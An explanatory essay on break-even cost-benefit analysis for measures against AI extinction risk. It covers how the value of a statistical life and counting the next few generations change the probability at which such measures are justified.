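# Counting the Next Few Generations When Deciding How Likely an AI Catastrophe Must Be to Justify Action

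## How a break-even probability is calculated, and why it matters who is counted

Break-even analysis is a method for deciding whether an action's benefits justify its costs when one of the quantities involved is unknown. The analyst works out what value that quantity would need for the benefits to equal the costs, then judges whether the true value is probably higher or lower. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), gives the example of a property company that does not know what rent its apartments will fetch. It knows that it comes out ahead at any rent above $800 a month and that less desirable apartments in the area rent for $900, so it can proceed without a forecast. US federal agencies use the same method for regulations whose benefits they cannot quantify.

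Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction (called an "AI catastrophe" here), but the probability is unknown, and measures against it could be very expensive. The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. Anyone who thinks the real probability is higher than that has a reason to pay for the measure.

The break-even probability depends on how many people's losses are counted. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from being born afterwards. Some calculations count only people alive today, some add the next few generations, and some include everyone who might ever live.

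### The formula

The calculation needs five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability of catastrophe without the measure | unknown |
| e | share of that probability that the measure removes | 10% |
| N | number of people in the count | 8.3 billion |
| v | value per death averted | $1 million |
| C | cost of the measure | $10 trillion |

Without the measure, the expected number of deaths is p × N. ("Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a 1% chance of 8.3 billion deaths comes to 83 million expected deaths.) The measure removes a share e of the probability and therefore averts e × p × N expected deaths, which are worth e × p × N × v in money. Setting that benefit equal to the cost C and solving for the probability gives the break-even value, p*:

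p* = C / (e × N × v)

In the baseline, e × N × v is 10% of 8.3 billion lives at $1 million each, or $830 trillion. Dividing the measure's $10 trillion cost by $830 trillion gives a break-even probability of about 1.2%. At that probability, the measure cuts the risk by 0.12 percentage points and averts 10 million expected deaths, which at $1 million each equals the $10 trillion cost. Each person on Earth would pay about $1,200 to lower their own chance of dying in the catastrophe by roughly 1 in 830.

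These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has proposed a $10 trillion programme with a known 10% effect, and only the population figure in the table is based on measurement. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month, which would raise p* from 1.20% to 1.22%.

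The effectiveness e deserves much more suspicion. Because p and e enter the formula only as a product, the baseline fixes only the cut in risk needed to break even, 0.12 percentage points. The break-even probability p* falls to 0.24% if the measure removes half the danger and rises to 12% if it removes one hundredth. A measure that removes less than about 0.12% of the danger is not worth $10 trillion even if catastrophe is certain.

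One way around this is to estimate the reduction in risk directly. Shulman and Thornley do so in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* for a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut this decade's risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting it for a ten-year delay, which is more than the package costs. On the same figures, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.062 percentage points.

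The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, though. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match everything we know about ours but vary in everything else. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar. It may well be, but their argument contains no data that would settle the question.

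A break-even threshold can let people reach a decision without settling every dispute about the odds. In a neighbouring field, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it also makes biological catastrophes possible. The two balance when such catastrophes kill an average of 0.16% of humanity a year, equivalent to losing half of humanity once every 320 years. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply 0.0021% for the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) and 0.0385% for experts in the field. These estimates differ by a factor of about 18, but both are well below the break-even rate, so on this accounting the benefits of science outweigh the danger whichever group is right. Sunstein argues that break-even analysis helps most when the analyst can put a lower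 or upper bound on the unknown. Without one, he concedes, critics can dismiss it as little more than a hunch.

Published thresholds do not all measure the same thing, so they are easy to compare wrongly. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would accept a one-off extinction risk from transformative AI, in exchange for its benefits, only if the risk were below 0.28%. The baseline's 1.2% is how likely a catastrophe must be to justify buying one particular measure at a given price. A cheaper or more effective measure would have a lower threshold, even if nobody's view of AI changed.

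### The money value of a life

The quantity v is the value of a statistical life, which is economists' term for the money value of preventing one expected death. It is estimated from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose, to use Sunstein's figures, that people will pay at most $90 each to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $9 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The value of a statistical life is then $9 million, though nobody in the group has put a price on their own life or anyone else's.

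Researchers estimate the $90 in two ways. They can ask people in surveys (stated preferences), or they can infer it from how much people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work (revealed preferences). Shulman and Thornley report that US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones more on surveys. Wages are a noisy measure because a car worker, for example, may have little idea how dangerous the factory is.

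The current American figure is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose web page carries the yearly updates. It was $9.1 million in 2012. The department raises it with prices and real incomes, because richer people pay more for the same safety. For the same reason, v should be much lower in a worldwide calculation, since most people are poorer than Americans. The baseline's $1 million is a round placeholder that isn't based on a study. Using the American value for everyone on Earth would lower p* to about 0.085%.

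*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator for fear that it would destroy the planet, argues that v should not shrink when the risk is tiny, because a death is the same whatever the odds were beforehand. It uses a standard $5 million per life, multiplied by the population of the Earth, and rejects the $50,000 per life that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had used in such a case. Posner reasoned that when a risk becomes very small, the compensation people demand falls faster than the risk does. In the AI baseline, Posner's figure gives a break-even probability of 24% and the article's gives 0.24%.

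Posner's argument does not apply well to AI, however, because the risks in question are not tiny. A cut of 1 in 830 is about 120 times the size of the one in Sunstein's example. If anything, the problem is that a value of a statistical life taken from small risks becomes less reliable as the risk grows. People who pay $90 to escape a small risk cannot keep paying at the same rate for ever larger ones, because they run out of money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of about $10 million per American life and finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. People in the poorest countries could not pay the baseline's $1,200 a head, though people in a rich country could, which is another reason to treat v as an assumption and try several values.

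### Who goes into the count

N and C have to cover the same population. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their main calculation because they assume the American government pays. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones never specifies who would spend the money, and suggests that the natural reading is national governments, each acting for its own citizens. The baseline here compares a cost to the whole world with the world's population.

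Deciding which generations to count is harder. Even a count of only the people a catastrophe would kill extends slightly beyond the present generation (everyone alive when the decision is made), because a catastrophe ten years away would also kill children born in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley measure this in life-years, where one life-year is one year lived by one person. They estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans already alive in 2025. That share alone is worth about $517 billion, which is enough for their package to pass a cost-benefit test. The choice of unit also matters, because counting lives gives an infant and a ninety-year-old equal weight, while counting life-years gives the infant more.

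Extinction kills everyone alive and also prevents every later birth. If a disaster instead kills 5 billion people and leaves more than 3 billion alive, the survivors go on having children, and the population may eventually recover. This disaster also prevents some births, since the dead would have had children, but far fewer than extinction does. Counting only deaths, losing all 8.3 billion people is about 1.7 times as bad as losing 5 billion. If prevented births also count as losses, which philosophers dispute, the gap becomes far wider.

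This leaves three options for whom to count. The first is to count only people alive now, so that prevented births add nothing to the loss. The second is to set a horizon and also count people born before it, such as children and grandchildren, or everyone born in the next 50 to 200 years. The third is to count all future people, with no end date. The usual assumptions are that the expected future population is enormous, that its lives would be good, and that more good lives make a better world. On those assumptions, Shulman and Thornley write, the third option makes the loss from extinction so great that even a minuscule reduction in the risk would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive.

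A horizon and a discount rate both limit the influence of the distant future, but in different ways. With a horizon of 100 years, a person born in year 99 has full weight and a person born in year 101 has none. A discount rate instead lowers the weight of a benefit by a constant percentage for each year of delay, on the grounds that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer benefits sooner. At 2% a year, one of the rates that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, a life saved 50 years from now has 37% of the weight of a life saved today. The weight falls to 14% after 100 years and 2% after 200. At 7%, the highest rate in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the weight falls by about half in ten years. Analysts can use a horizon and a discount rate together, but then they can't tell from the result how much the horizon alone contributed.

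To bring future people into the formula, let m be the multiplier: the total stake with future people included, divided by the stake of the present generation alone. The break-even probability becomes

p* = C / (e × m × N × v)

If m is 1, only the present generation counts and the baseline stays at 1.2%. An m of 2 lowers it to 0.6%, and an m of 4 lowers it to 0.3%. Horizons of 50 to 200 years produce roughly this range. Counting all future people might put m at a million or more. At a million, the baseline measure would be worth its $10 trillion cost if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 83 million.

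A multiplier of two to four changes a decision only if the real probability lies between the threshold without the multiplier and the lower threshold with it. Shulman and Thornley cite two estimates of the danger from AI: 10% over the next century, from the philosopher Toby Ord, and 5%, the median answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. (Both cover more than extinction; the survey question included the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.) Both are well above 1.2%, so a person who accepts either estimate and the baseline inputs should buy the measure for the sake of people alive today, and counting grandchildren as well does not change the decision. But if the measure removes only 1% of the danger, the threshold rises to 12%, and both estimates fall below it. A multiplier of 3 lowers that threshold to 4%, and both estimates are above it again.

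## The view that people alive today are enough to justify action

The simplest break-even calculation counts only the present generation, which sets the multiplier at 1. This suits people who think we owe nothing to the unborn. Some people who think the unborn matter enormously also prefer it, because they expect it to justify most of what they want and to persuade far more people.

### Why leave future people out

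Almost everyone agrees that killing billions of people would be terrible, and a calculation that counts only those deaths needs no other moral assumption. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would also be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent so many lives, but many people reject that premise. According to the EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, even if future people have no moral weight, an existential catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable because it would cut short every living person's life. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh similarly says in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that nobody needs "heroic ethical assumptions" to conclude that the risk deserves serious attention, though he also finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth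 living have no value.

Counting only people alive today also fits what governments already do. Shulman and Thornley report that executive orders since the Reagan administration have required US agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and that courts have struck down rules when agencies gave the results too little weight. Risk assessments rarely include the value of future generations' existence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this among the failings that leave humanity badly prepared for extinction risks. But the omission helps someone trying to get a measure funded, because officials can apply a familiar test without taking a side in moral philosophy.

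Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against using only part of this method. An advocate could count all future lives when working out a measure's cost per life saved, then compare that cost with the threshold that governments use for saving people alive today. A government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) includes a calculation by the writer Bryan Walsh of how much it would be worth spending to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike if future people count. Suppose humanity lasts another 50 million years and 3 quadrillion more people are born. At only $50,000 a life, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on prevention, more than nine times the value of the global economy.

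Shulman and Thornley think that a government that took the premise seriously would impose extreme costs in practice. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even very small risks, or build underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never see the rest of the world. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it.

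This is a good argument against counting all future generations, but a much weaker one against counting only a few. Walsh's figures imply an annual chance of 1 in 200,000. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the same reasoning supports spending about $2 billion a year, and a multiplier of 4 raises that to $8 billion. Part of the objection still holds. Only living people vote, and a measure that is barely justified with a multiplier of 4 costs them four times what it is worth to them.

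Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would gain little by asking for more than the ordinary test allows. Most of the best measures against extinction are cheap enough to pass it, and once those are in place, further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection of outbreaks would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the combined risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

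The argument depends on the effective measures being cheap. Shulman and Thornley list slowing down dangerous technologies among the things governments could do only at extreme cost. If preventing an AI catastrophe required that, a policy that passed the ordinary test might leave much of the danger.

### The price of everyone now alive

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. According to Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, Posner takes 6 billion deaths, doubles the number to allow for future lives never lived, and values each life at $50,000. The present generation alone accounts for $300 trillion.

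Posner then runs the break-even calculation backwards, dividing what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is the annual probability implied by the spending. If the real probability is much higher, society should spend more. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, which against a $600 trillion loss implies a probability of about 1 in 150 million. Asteroids 10 kilometres across, large enough to kill most or all people, strike every 50 to 100 million years, so the budget was roughly in line with the risk.

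The result is very different for a two-kilometre asteroid, which Posner assumes would kill 1.5 billion people. Because humanity would survive, he does not double the deaths. He values each life at $2 million, so the loss is $3 quadrillion and the implied probability is about 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability is 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher.

On these figures, an asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity does five times as much damage as one that kills everybody. This is because Posner cuts the value of a life a hundredfold when the risk is below one in a million, and Parson finds none of his reasons for doing so "remotely persuasive". Parson also objects that the backwards calculation ignores whether spending works. If no measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is nothing, however terrible the disaster. Posner never did the calculation for AI, because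 he thought dangerous superintelligent machines were decades of scientific progress away.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, includes the effect of spending on the risk and leaves out future people. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so people who are never born lose nothing. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38, and worldwide life expectancy was 70.5, so Lewis assumes that extinction would cause each person to lose 32.5 years, or 247 billion life-years in total. This estimate is a little low because people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. He puts the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and supposes that a project costing $1 billion a year would remove one hundredth of that risk.

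Multiplying these figures gives about 247,000 life-years saved per year of spending, at roughly $4,000 per life-year. Lewis's model uses ranges instead of single values and gives a mean of $9,200, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000. He concludes that the project is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than the marginal health spending of rich countries. He calls the estimate's limitations "nigh-innumerable". The largest is that the one-hundredth figure is an assumption borrowed from earlier work on biological risks.

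The result also depends on when the danger arrives. If only people alive in 2018 count, the same project is worth less in 2028, because some of those people will have died and the babies born since hardly matter. Lewis notes that other person-affecting views count whoever is alive when the disaster happens. On those views, a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms its victims even though none of them exists when someone plants it.

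### What Americans would pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley's proposed package passes a cost-benefit test even when only Americans already alive count, but most of it is for biosecurity. They allow up to $400 billion for the package. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They estimate that the package as a whole would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points, so their calculation doesn't show what the AI measures would achieve by themselves.

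They assume a 17% risk of global catastrophe over the next century, which combines Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. That is about 1.85% per decade, so to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the package has to remove roughly one-eighteenth of it. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate, and at that level the benefits are more than five times the cost.

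If the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the result depends heavily on the value of life. Health economists often put a dollar value on quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health. Shulman and Thornley find that at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the cut in risk is worth about $412 billion. If 80% of that goes to Americans already alive, as in the main calculation, their share is about $330 billion, which is more than the itemised costs but less than the full $400 billion. At $50,000, a figure that US analysts frequently cite, the benefit is less than either cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that this figure has no principled basis and has not been adjusted for inflation or rising incomes since the mid-1990s.

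Jones looks at AI alone and begins with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so a similar sacrifice could make sense. Jones admits that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also weak because shutting down the economy was itself the safety measure in the pandemic, whereas AI safety spending has to fund research that may not work. Jones tries to address this difference in his model.

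In the model, an average person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. Humanity then either goes extinct or survives, and survivors live out the rest of their lives. Safety spending lowers the probability of extinction, but each extra dollar does less than the last, and part of the risk remains however much people spend. In the baseline, the risk of extinction starts at 1%, and spending can remove up to half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption at $56,000 a year.

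With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
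| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% |

The last row adds a future population as large as the present one. Jones values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so he says the change is equivalent to tripling the stake. In the blog post *preventing the terminator scenario*, the investor Klement describes this variant as placing value on our children and grandchildren, though Jones specifies only the number of people, not when they are born.

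Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. When only living people count, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing is best in 33.1% of simulations, usually because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. When one future generation also counts, the average rises to 18.4% and the share of simulations where spending nothing is best falls to 15.0%. Some spending is therefore justified only by counting that generation in about 18% of simulations.

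However, these spending figures look much too high on Jones's own inputs. In the model, a year's GDP is about $56,000 per person, and spending all of it would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Jones values the average person's remaining life a decade from now, after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, or $6.7 million, so the cut is worth about $17,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $88,000 per person, for a reduction in risk worth about $22,000.

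The discrepancy seems to come from the equation for the best level of spending in the March 2025 version of the paper. That equation weighs the value of life against one year of sacrifice instead of ten. With all ten years of costs included, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, so people who care only about themselves should spend nothing. Tripling the stake raises the return to about $1.25, which justifies some spending but far less than 29.5% of GDP. The simulations use the same equation, so their percentages are doubtful too.

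The Australian Treasury lecture uses Jones's result as its main evidence that the present generation's interests are enough to justify action. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans, without considering what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If that objection is right, catastrophe is less likely, whichever generations count. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

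*The Economics of p(doom)* supports heavy spending with a different model. Even if the risk is about 1%, its planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But in the model, the spending removes the risk entirely, and both the payments and the benefits continue forever. The result therefore doesn't show that a real, partly effective measure would be worth its price to people alive today.

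### Weaker or more expensive measures

Posner's argument for spending more on two-kilometre asteroids can hold even if his estimates contain large errors. On his figures, the expected loss is $12 billion a year. Without counting any future people, removing 1% of the danger would be worth $120 million a year, or thirty times the $4 million budget.

Lewis's project has less room for error. If it were ten times less effective than he assumes, a life-year would cost about $92,000, just under the $100,000 value in Shulman and Thornley's health calculation. If it were a hundred times less effective, a life-year would cost $920,000, and a multiplier of 4 would reduce that only to $230,000.

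Shulman and Thornley's main calculation leaves an even smaller margin. At the full cost of $400 billion, the package has to cut the risk by at least 0.077 percentage points to be worthwhile for Americans already alive, and they assume it cuts the risk by 0.1 points. If their preferred estimate of 0.5 points is right, the cost could rise more than sixfold before the package stopped being worthwhile.

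All these calculations also consider one programme at a time. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, this can mislead when there are several possible catastrophes, because after society has dealt with one, it is somewhat less willing to pay to avert the next, even if the next programme's price and effectiveness haven't changed. A measure against AI could therefore be worth its price on its own but not as one of many programmes.

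### The costs at which future people change the verdict

Rearranging the break-even formula shows that a measure is worthwhile at a cost of up to e × p × N × v if only the present generation counts, and up to m times that if future people count too. The choice of horizon changes the decision only if the cost lies between these two limits. The table uses the baseline inputs, including the assumption that the measure removes 10% of the risk.

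| Probability of catastrophe | Most the measure can cost, present generation only | With a multiplier of 2 | With a multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.83 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| 1% | $8.3 trillion | $16.6 trillion | $33.2 trillion |
| 5% | $41.5 trillion | $83 trillion | $166 trillion |

If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the baseline measure, which costs $10 trillion, is too expensive when only the present generation counts but is justified with a multiplier of 2. At 5% it is justified without a multiplier, and at 0.1% it is not justified even with a multiplier of 4. If the measure removes only 1% of the risk, every limit in the table falls to a tenth of its value.

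Posner's book gives the example of a particle accelerator that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start in 2000. There was a remote possibility that it would produce an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet. Parson reports that Posner put the accelerator's net benefit at $400 million. Posner took the chance of disaster to be 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years of operation, this gives an expected loss of $250 million, or $500 million with his doubling for future lives. The $400 million benefit falls between the two, so the accelerator should be cancelled only if future lives are counted.

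Small changes to the other inputs could also have settled whether to build the accelerator. Parson points out that it wouldn't be worth building, even with no risk of disaster, if its benefits were worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million. A risk assessment at the European laboratory CERN put the probability of disaster at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, which would reduce the expected loss to about $10 million, and the doubling would then not affect the decision.

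Shulman and Thornley describe another measure in this range, though to make a different point. It would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade. They say it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Counting future Americans could also make it worthwhile for the United States alone. The benefit to Americans already alive is $517 billion, so a multiplier of 2 brings the total to $1.03 trillion. This works only if the analyst doesn't apply Shulman and Thornley's 7% discount rate to later generations, because at that rate a life saved 30 years from now counts for only 13% as much as one saved today.

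Democratic acceptability then depends on how much living people would pay to benefit those not yet born. The $1 trillion measure costs $483 billion more than it is worth to Americans already alive. Divided among 330 million people, the difference is about $1,460 each, or $146 a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley accept that governments should count what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments, including commitments to future generations. For measures that mainly help the distant future, they give the example of $5 per person per year, which would raise $1.65 billion annually.

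People's views on extinction can shift with what they are asked to consider, at least in surveys. In one survey, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, so their answers don't show whether people would pay $146 a year.

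## The view that the next few generations count as well

Public works often protect people who do not exist when the work begins. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a forum post, describes someone in 2022 who is considering a job on sea walls for Bangladesh. The government builds the walls over the next 20 years, and the walls save thousands of lives when a typhoon strikes in 2042. Someone who thinks only people alive in 2022 matter has to find out how many of those saved are over 20 and ignore the rest, which the post calls absurd.

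The sea walls protect children who will be born whether or not anyone builds the walls. Extinction stops people from being born at all, and philosophers dispute whether that is a loss. Defenders of a limited horizon assume that it is, but they stop counting after 50, 100 or 200 years. They therefore need to justify both including people who are not yet alive and excluding those who would live after the cutoff.

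Some who hold this view appeal to people's special ties to their near descendants. Others hold that everyone matters equally, whenever they are born, but that forecasts more than a century or two ahead are too unreliable to use.

Generations convert only roughly into years. If nobody has children after 40, the last child of anyone alive in 2026 will be born by 2066 and the last grandchild by 2106. A 50-year horizon would then cover all the present generation's future children, and a 100-year horizon would cover all its grandchildren. Two hundred years is about seven generations, and a principle often attributed to the Great Law of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy is that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation ahead.

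### Ties to children and grandchildren

In 1972 the philosopher Martin Golding argued that we have obligations to the members of our moral community, and that future people belong to it only if we can expect to share some idea of a good life with them. The further ahead we look, the less we know about how people will live and what would be good for them. Golding concluded that we should focus mainly on the generations closest to our own.

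We may have no idea what people in 2300 will want from a city. That is a better reason to leave them out of city planning than out of decisions about extinction, because they must be alive to get anything they want.

John Passmore argued in *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) that people love their children and grandchildren but can't love remote descendants about whom they know nothing. But those grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own to love, so a chain of love extends into the future even though each generation looks after only the next few.

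This division of labour makes sense for forests, buildings and public debt. Each generation passes them on in decent condition and trusts its successors to do the same. But if the people alive today fail to prevent extinction, they will have no successors, so the usual reason for leaving the distant future to somebody else doesn't apply. Passmore's argument explains why people care most about their grandchildren, but it gives much weaker support for ignoring everyone after them when the danger is extinction.

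Avner de-Shalit's *Why Posterity Matters* (1995) bases our obligations to future generations on community instead of love. He argues that a community can span several generations if their members share a culture and debate the same values. As the culture changes, the community gradually fades, and so do the obligations of justice within it. He thinks we still owe remote generations basic humanity, such as not doing them serious harm. Because the community fades gradually, his view doesn't give a particular year in which to stop counting.

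John Rawls supports this view less than he first appears to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to, though they know they are all contemporaries. They could therefore agree to save nothing for their successors. To prevent this, Rawls supposes that they represent family lines and care about at least the next two generations. But he uses that assumption to derive a duty to save that binds each generation in turn, and he rejects giving people less weight just because they live later. He is also asking how much to leave to successors who will exist, not how bad it would be if there were none.

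Economists have a model of the family that turns this kind of concern into a number. In the model, parents care about their own consumption and also about their children's welfare, to which they give a weight *a* between 0 and 1. The children care about their own children in the same way. A parent therefore gives weight *a* to children, *a*² to grandchildren, *a*³ to great-grandchildren, and so on. If every generation is the same size and has equally good lives, the multiplier is

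m = 1 + a + a² + a³ + … = 1 / (1 − a)

A weight of one half gives a multiplier of 2, and a weight of three quarters gives 4. So a multiplier between 2 and 4 can come from concern that fades with each generation but never reaches zero, as well as from a cutoff. With a weight of one half, children and grandchildren account for three quarters of what future people add, and all later generations account for the rest.

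The model gives no way to determine what *a* should be. It also describes what parents care about, so a government using it would have to decide whether to adopt the same weights on behalf of everyone, including people without children.

### How people value lives saved in the future

One way to choose the weights is to ask the public. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, did this in telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In one version, respondents heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years unless the government acted. The government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same, and had to choose between saving the 100 now and the 200 later.

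A follow-up question raised the number of future lives saved for people who had chosen the present programme and lowered it for those who had chosen the future one. Cropper and her co-authors used the answers to estimate how many future lives the median respondent would regard as equal to one life saved today. A different group of 442 to 528 people answered for each horizon.

| Years until the lives are saved | Future lives equal to one saved today | Implied discount rate per year |
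|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

These weights greatly reduce a two- to fourfold multiplier. Suppose that the population stays constant and everyone lives to 100, so that each year's births replace 1% of the population. If everyone born counts fully, a century of births doubles the stake. If each person instead gets the weight that the median respondent gave to a life saved in the year of their birth, those births add only about 15%.

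But respondents disagreed so much that the median isn't a good guide to what any one of them thought. Given a choice between saving 100 people today and 7,000 people in 100 years, 47% chose to save the 100. At the other extreme, around 10% at each time horizon preferred the future programme even when it saved fewer people, and some of them said they felt responsible for future generations.

The surveys also found that, for horizons of 25 years or more, people with children under 18 at home discounted future lives more heavily than others did, by about 1.45 percentage points a year. This is awkward for the view that love of one's children produces concern for the future. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children, and in 25 years they will be adults. The result suggests that having a family can draw people's attention to the present,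 but it doesn't refute Passmore, since a parent who worries about a toddler may also care about grandchildren. However, the 40 percent of the national sample who said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families were not significantly more likely to choose the one that saved lives in the present.

The stated reasons matter more for a break-even calculation. In the Washington, D.C. survey, which used horizons of 25 and 50 years, the researchers asked people who always chose the present programme why they did so. About 32% said that one should live day by day, another 31% said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Only 6.5% said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's.

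Progress and uncertainty are reasons to doubt that a future programme will be needed or will work, but they don't imply that a future person's life is worth less. Cropper and her co-authors concede that people who mentioned technology may not have been answering the intended question. In the break-even formula, doubts about whether a measure will work already lower *e*, the share of the risk it removes. An analyst who also used the survey's discount rates would count some of these doubts twice.

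Later research suggests that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The dissertation *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* notes that much of the earlier work had concluded that people care much less about future generations. A survey of 401 people, published in 2003, tested that conclusion by asking the question in several ways. The apparent preference for present lives varied widely between versions, because some drew attention to considerations such as uncertainty and others obscured them. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for the present generation over future ones.

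Studies that do find a preference for the present also differ in their estimates. In one, people discounted lives saved after 20 years at 25% a year and those saved after 100 years at 8% a year. At those rates, one life today counts as much as about 87 lives in 20 years or 2,200 in a century. The century figure is fifty times the one Cropper and her co-authors found for the same period.

Uncertainty probably doesn't fully explain why people value future lives less. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 5,095 Americans chose between saving fewer people now and possibly saving more people in later generations. They valued the future lives less as the chance of saving them fell, and also as the generations became more distant. Some philosophers think that answers like these reflect social distance, so that people discount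 future strangers for the same reason that they give less to a distant acquaintance than to a close friend. If so, the surveys fit the argument from relationships quite well. But the victims in Cropper's question were anonymous at every date, so respondents had no closer tie to those dying this year than being alive at the same time.

All these surveys describe what people prefer, which can differ from what they ought to prefer. They also concern people who will exist and need saving, so they don't measure how much anyone minds if future people are never born.

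### Counting only as far ahead as we can forecast

A person can refuse to favor relatives, compatriots or contemporaries and still count only the next 100 years, because later losses are hard to estimate. To estimate how much would be lost in the year 2200 if humanity had already gone extinct, an analyst needs to know whether humanity would otherwise have survived until then, how many children people would be having, and whether their lives would be good. An error on any of these questions compounds the errors on the others.

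Population projections diverge quickly when they assume different birth rates. A population stays steady at about 2.1 children per woman. If women instead average 1.5 children, each generation is about 0.7 times the size of the last, and if they average 2.5, it is about 1.2 times the size. The next generation is therefore 1.7 times as large on the high assumption as on the low one, the third is 4.6 times as large, and the seventh is 36 times as large.

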